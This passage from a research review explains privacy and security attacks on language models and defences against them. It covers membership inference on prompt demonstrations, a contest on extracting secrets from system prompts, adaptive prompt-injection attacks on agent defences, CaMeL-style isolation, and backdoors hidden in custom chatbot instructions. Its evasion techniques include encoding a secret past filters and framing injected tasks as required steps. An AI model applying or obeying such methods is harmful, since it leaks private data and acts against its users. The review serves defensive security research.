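Other private methods keep the real records and add noise to the answers. In one, noisy voting, the system splits the demonstrations into small groups, gets a label from the model for each group, adds noise to the vote counts and returns the winning label. Every answer uses up some of the privacy allowance, so the system can answer only a limited number of questions, whereas synthetic examples, once made, can serve any number of users. Choi and colleagues also found that, even without the noise, voting was less accurate than an ordinary prompt.

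Membership inference can show that a system leaks more than its privacy guarantee allows. An auditor measures an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates and calculates the smallest ε that would permit them. Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025) found two faulty designs this way in *SnapAudit*. One was a noisy-voting system that used a standard formula that adds too little noise when ε is large. The audit measured an ε of 17.3 where the system guaranteed 16. The other was a method that generates text by averaging replies as vectors. It underestimated how much one record could affect the output when all the records were in a single group, and the audit measured an ε of about 25 where the guarantee was also 16.

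### Newer models and retrieved examples

Most of the 2024 paper's results come from prompts with a single demonstration, all its tasks are classification tasks, and its models are now old. It also measures average leakage over randomly drawn records, which Choi and colleagues argue can understate the danger to an unusual record.

They measured the worst case by planting a string of 64 random characters among 20 demonstrations and asking the model, in effect, whether the string was there. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1. The attack succeeded completely against protective instructions and against a filter in which GPT-5 checked each reply for leaks. The filter stopped a prompt injection that asked for the private data outright, but it missed the membership attack because the reply was an ordinary label. Brainwash also relies on replies of this kind.

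A random string is easier to spot in a prompt than a patient's note, but asking the model directly now works for ordinary records too. Xia and colleagues put AGNews stories in the prompts of Llama-3.1-8B and asked whether a given story was present. At a normal level of randomness in its replies, the model said "yes" every time the story was there and never when it was absent. This method, called Inquiry, was useless against GPT-3.5. It probably works now because newer models are better at following instructions and searching their input.

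He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, also found that direct questions worked surprisingly well on systems that suggest films, books or beauty products. Telling the system to answer "I don't know" to such questions stopped the attack almost entirely. Instructions did not work for Choi's team, but those instructions did not forbid that specific question, and the attack disguised it as a labelling task.

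The instruction was much less effective against two attacks that resemble normal requests. One counts how many recommendations match those in the victim's demonstration. The other changes a few items in the victim's history and checks whether the recommendations stay mostly the same. Like Brainwash, it tests how strongly the model resists a false cue. Llama 4 and GPT-OSS seemed more vulnerable than older models, but the evidence is fairly thin because He and colleagues used 100 members and 100 non-members per test and reported only the best result for each combination of model and attack. The trend appears to be the opposite for training data, where *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that newer models such as GPT-4o are harder to attack.

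Retrieval puts more patients at risk. If the clinic's chatbot has six fixed demonstrations, only six patients are at risk. If it instead searches a database of 6,000 notes for the ones most like each new message, an attacker who sends a patient's note will probably pull that note into the prompt, so all 6,000 patients are exposed.

Kulkarni and colleagues studied this arrangement in 2026 for systems that answer questions about a passage of text. They compared their own attacks with others, including Repeat and Brainwash, although their main text credits both to a different paper. When the attacker had the exact passage, Repeat caught 62% to 93% of members against Pythia-1.4B at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on the dataset, far more than either of the new attacks. When the attacker had only a paraphrase, it caught 5% to 35%. On the larger Gemma-7B, also with paraphrases, both attacks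 were barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.53 for Brainwash and 0.54 to 0.57 for Repeat.

The comparison puts Brainwash at a disadvantage because the attack needs a short list of labels. For these open-ended questions, Kulkarni's team had to use a meaningless dummy answer instead of a plausible wrong one. Even so, the results suggest that both attacks need nearly the exact text. An employer who has only heard roughly what a patient wrote would learn little from them.

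The new attacks handle paraphrases better. In one, the attacker sends only the opening words of a passage and asks a question about it. A correct answer suggests that the system has retrieved the rest. This worked well on the smaller models but much less well on Gemma-7B. In the other, the attacker runs a second model to estimate the probabilities that the service hides. This attack's AUC on Gemma-7B was between 0.81 and 0.90. It relies on the service passing on the user's text unchecked, so a developer can weaken it by accepting the passage and the question in separate fields.

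Kulkarni's team also tested a defence against the attack that withholds most of the passage. The server prompts the model several times with different retrieved examples, collects the most common words from the answers and has the model write a final answer from those. Only one of the prompts can contain the target record, so the record has less influence on the final answer. With five prompts, the attack's AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.57. The defence has no mathematical guarantee, and adding one is difficult because existing private methods get part of their protection from choosing records at random, whereas a retrieval system picks the closest match.

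## Testing whether a defence holds

Wen's team tested its three combined defences against membership inference with an attack it already had. A real attacker would find out how the defences work and change the attack to target them. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. In 2024, Wen took part in a contest built around adaptive attacks at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

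### A contest over a six-character secret

The organisers put a random six-character string in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B. Defending teams could protect it with further instructions in the prompt, a Python program that edited the model's replies, and a filter in which a language model edited them. Each could be at most 512 characters long. A model that refuses every request would never reveal the string, so the organisers also tested each defence on ordinary exam questions and rejected those that made the model much less useful.

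Attackers first practised on copies of the defences with random secrets. They then attacked the scored versions, with ten guesses at each secret, and the defenders could no longer change anything. An attacking team's score for breaking a defence was

score = (1050 − 50 × chats + bonus) × 0.85ⁿ

where *chats* is the number of conversations the team used and *n* is the number of teams that have broken the defence. The first team to break it gets a bonus of 200, the second 100 and the third 50. If a team breaks a defence first, using three chats, and one other team breaks it later, the first team scores (1050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85² ≈ 795. Easy targets soon lose their value. A secret that 20 teams extract is worth only about 4% of what it was at the start.

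The contest drew 163 teams, and 44 of the 72 defences they submitted passed the usefulness check. Attackers held 137,063 chats with these defences and extracted the secret in 5,461 of them, or 4%. A defence fails if its secret leaks even once, and attackers broke all 44. The organisers' announcement, SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024), reports that the winning attackers broke more than 30 on the first day. The best two defences, both by a team called Hestia, were broken three times in total.

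All three prize-winning defence teams used decoys, which are fake secrets for the model to give away instead of the real one. The decoys never changed, so attackers who kept getting the same string guessed that it was fake, told the model to ignore it and tried again.

The filters removed the secret from replies, along with obvious variants such as the same string in capitals. Attackers got round them by having the model describe the secret or spell it out in a simple code. An attacker needs only one code that the filter's designer didn't anticipate. A more capable model can make the secret harder to protect with a filter. Hestia's members noticed that six of the seven best defences used Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was better at obeying the defender's instructions. Once an attacker had got GPT-3.5 to disobey those instructions, it could also follow complicated instructions for disguising the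 secret. Llama-2 usually changed the secret only slightly, so the filter caught it.

Filters can also leak information. Debenedetti and colleagues describe some defences that behaved differently only when a reply contained the exact secret, so attackers could check a guess without using one of their ten attempts. Other filters replaced the secret's characters wherever they appeared. Attackers could ask simple questions, see which letters in the answers had changed, and work out what the secret contained. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025), which Wen co-authored, also uses a chatbot's responses, in this case to identify its safety filter.

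Attackers succeeded more often in longer chats, extracting the secret in about 3% of chats with a single attacker message and about 10% of those with four or more. They found that a model was more likely to cooperate after a few harmless questions. A request spread over several messages is also harder to filter because no single message looks suspicious. However, part of the difference may arise because attackers have more reason to continue a chat that is going well.

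These teams knew exactly which six characters to protect. The clinic's developer would have a harder job, because a patient's note can leak in paraphrase, in translation or one detail at a time.

### Wen's part in the contest

Wen competed in the contest and is not among the 13 organisers listed on its website, LLM CTF. Wen reports on a personal homepage that "our team secured second place" but does not name the team. The contest report lists Wen among the authors who submitted prize-winning entries.

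A team whose name was a shrug emoticon came second in the attack track, where it broke 41 defences. RSLLM came second in the defence track with a Llama-2 defence that five teams broke.

Neither the report nor the results announcement lists each team's members, but Wen was probably on the attack team, judging by the order and affiliations of the report's authors. The list seems to keep team-mates together, and Wen's name appears among those of four Microsoft researchers. They include Ahmed Salem, Wen's co-author on the dynamic backdoor paper, who also took a doctorate at CISPA under Backes, according to Microsoft's *Ahmed Salem*. The next five authors all work in Zurich and were presumably the RSLLM team.

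### Where prompt-injection defence stands

Research since 2024 has concentrated on agents, systems in which a language model can take actions such as sending email. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. If the clinic let its chatbot look up records and send email, a patient's message could contain an instruction to forward someone else's file.

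Most defences did well in their designers' own tests but badly in later ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Some targeted prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful content out of the model. The team used automated attacks that repeatedly tried prompts on the defended model and used the results to write better ones. It also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Over 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

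Three of the 12 defences change the prompt. The two aimed mainly at prompt injection are spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but an automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack on prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not stop this attack, and may even give the agent more reason to comply.

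Nasr's team gave its attackers plenty of computing power and, for some defences, access to the model's weights. Few real attackers have both. The team replies that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can break it in a day on rented hardware. Weaker attackers can also succeed. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker few attempts and told it only whether each one had worked. PIGuard, a filter trained to spot injections, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the new attacks succeeded 28% of the time. That rate is well below 95%, though still far too high for an agent that can make payments or send out medical records.

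Ma and colleagues found that attacks were much more successful when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever a document or message called for. Asking the clinic's agent to "deal with this message" is therefore riskier than asking it to book a particular appointment.

A failed adaptive attack doesn't show that a defence is strong, because the attack itself may not have worked properly. *RAISED* (2026), for example, presents a way of training agents to resist injections. In most set-ups, an automated attack on the trained models never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper leaves those runs out of its results and claims protection only against fixed attacks. A claim that a defence "withstood adaptive attacks" is more convincing if the same attack beats an undefended model.

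Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by the middle of 2025. Fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker, in which groups of AI agents worked on each attack using a shared board for notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far. In each of the 100 test scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model take an action unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and hidden text is meant to make the model record somebody's vital signs. The strongest attackers could still succeed against even the most resistant models, and every model they targeted became more vulnerable as the attacker's own model improved.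 Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, had very low resistance.

These tests are in one way easier for the attacker than real life because most of the actions are harmless. A model that agrees to record a blood pressure reading might still refuse to email a patient's file to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues respond that an attacker can combine harmless steps to produce a harmful result. They also switched off Google's protections around Gemini, so their results describe the model on its own rather than the product people use.

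### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Another approach is to assume that some injections will get through and limit the damage they can do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends CaMeL, the best-known example. Suppose a receptionist asks the clinic's agent to summarise today's messages and email the summary to the duty doctor. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarised and sends the result to the doctor. A second model, which cannot send email or use any other tool, reads the messages and writes the summary. An instruction hidden in a message can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the messages. The system also records where each piece of data came from, so the clinic can set rules such as never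 emailing patient records to an outside address.

This protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that read a database of job applicants and one that sent messages. They hid an order in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinator had the data summarised and passed the summary, which included the hidden order, to the messaging agent as part of its request. The messaging agent treats such requests as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the order and added the extra email to its program.

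The team's solution is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On its benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channels. The 0.2% figure is misleading, because the team had already built an attack that beat CaMeL on each agent. Separate channels made the agents less useful, but the loss was modest for the most capable models. The experiments used CaMeL without any rules about where data may go, so they tested only whether an attacker could change the agents' plans.

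Progent, another design of this kind, restricts which tools an agent may use and how. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack written specifically to beat it did no better. One handwritten attack is weak evidence, but Ma and colleagues' automated search did not beat Progent either. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, Progent was the only one that also withstood the search. However, with Progent the agent completed 28.5% of office tasks, down from 56.3%, and the system needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

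CaMeL would not protect the six notes in the clinic's prompt, because it is designed for trusted users and guards against attacks in the material an agent reads. In both the clinic's case and the SaTML contest, the user is the attacker. The surest protection is to take the real notes out of the prompt, though the contest's rules did not allow this for the secret.

### When the prompt's author is the attacker

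CaMeL also relies on the people who set up the agent. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024), by Zhang, Li, Wen and colleagues, considers what happens when the author of the prompt is dishonest. Anyone can write instructions for an existing model and offer the result as a custom chatbot, and its users often can't see those instructions. If the clinic adopted a ready-made chatbot to sort its messages, the instructions might contain a backdoor that marks a message "routine" whenever a certain trigger appears. The trigger can be a word, a type of sentence or a topic, which is the hardest to notice.

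The attacker doesn't need to train anything or change the model's weights. The team tested six language models on five text-classification datasets, and the backdoors worked without making the chatbots noticeably worse at their normal task. Triggers planted only in the demonstrations had almost no effect in *Last One Standing*, so a backdoor is more dangerous in the prompt's instructions.

The paper proposes two defences, and both reduced the attack's success. In one, a language model checks each sentence of the instructions for a suspicious purpose, so only someone who can read the instructions can use it. The other adds an instruction to disregard the backdoor. It depends on the model following that instruction over the backdoor's, and Nasr's results give little reason to trust such a defence against an attacker who knows about it.

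### Adversarial training and poisoned pictures

Before turning to language models, Wen tested adversarial training, a defence that many researchers considered sufficient against data poisoning. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023), by Wen, Zhao and colleagues, concerns image classifiers. The attacker makes tiny changes to the training pictures so that a classifier trained on them does badly on unaltered ones. A photographer might do this to make published pictures useless to companies that train on them without permission.

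Adversarial training is a way of teaching a classifier to cope with small changes. At each step, the trainer looks for the small change to a picture that confuses the classifier most, then trains the classifier to get the changed picture right. In symbols, the trainer chooses the classifier's weights *θ* to minimise

Σ max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), where no entry of *δ* is larger than ε_adv

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* is its label, *δ* is the change and *L* is the classifier's error. The trainer's budget, ε_adv, limits the size of *δ*, and the poisoner has a similar budget, ε_poi.

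Researchers believed that adversarial training would protect a classifier as long as the trainer's limit on pixel changes, ε_adv, was at least as large as the poisoner's, ε_poi. The original of each poisoned picture is then among the altered versions that the trainer considers. The classifier's error on the original can't be higher than its error on the worst of those versions, so reducing the worst-case error should also reduce the error on clean pictures.

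That reasoning is correct, but it helps only if training can make the worst-case error small. Earlier poisons mostly altered faint patterns that adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore. Wen's team instead targeted features that remain useful after small changes. They measured these features with a separate, adversarially trained classifier and altered each picture so that its features moved away from the average of its own class, or towards the average of the nearest other class. The classes then overlap, which the paper calls entangled features. Training can no longer separate them well, so the worst-case error stays high and the guarantee offers little protection.

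The team tested this on CIFAR-10, allowing the attacker and the trainer each to shift every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier's accuracy fell by 13.31 percentage points, about seven times the drop from earlier poisons and as much as the drop from discarding 83% of the training data. The attack also worked when the trainer was allowed larger shifts than the attacker, and when the attacker could poison only some of the pictures.

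Adversarial training is still useful, because poisons of this kind can reduce an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy to nearly chance. The result also doesn't carry over directly to language models. A poisoner can shift every pixel in an image slightly without anyone noticing, but text is made of separate words, and changing one is visible to any reader.
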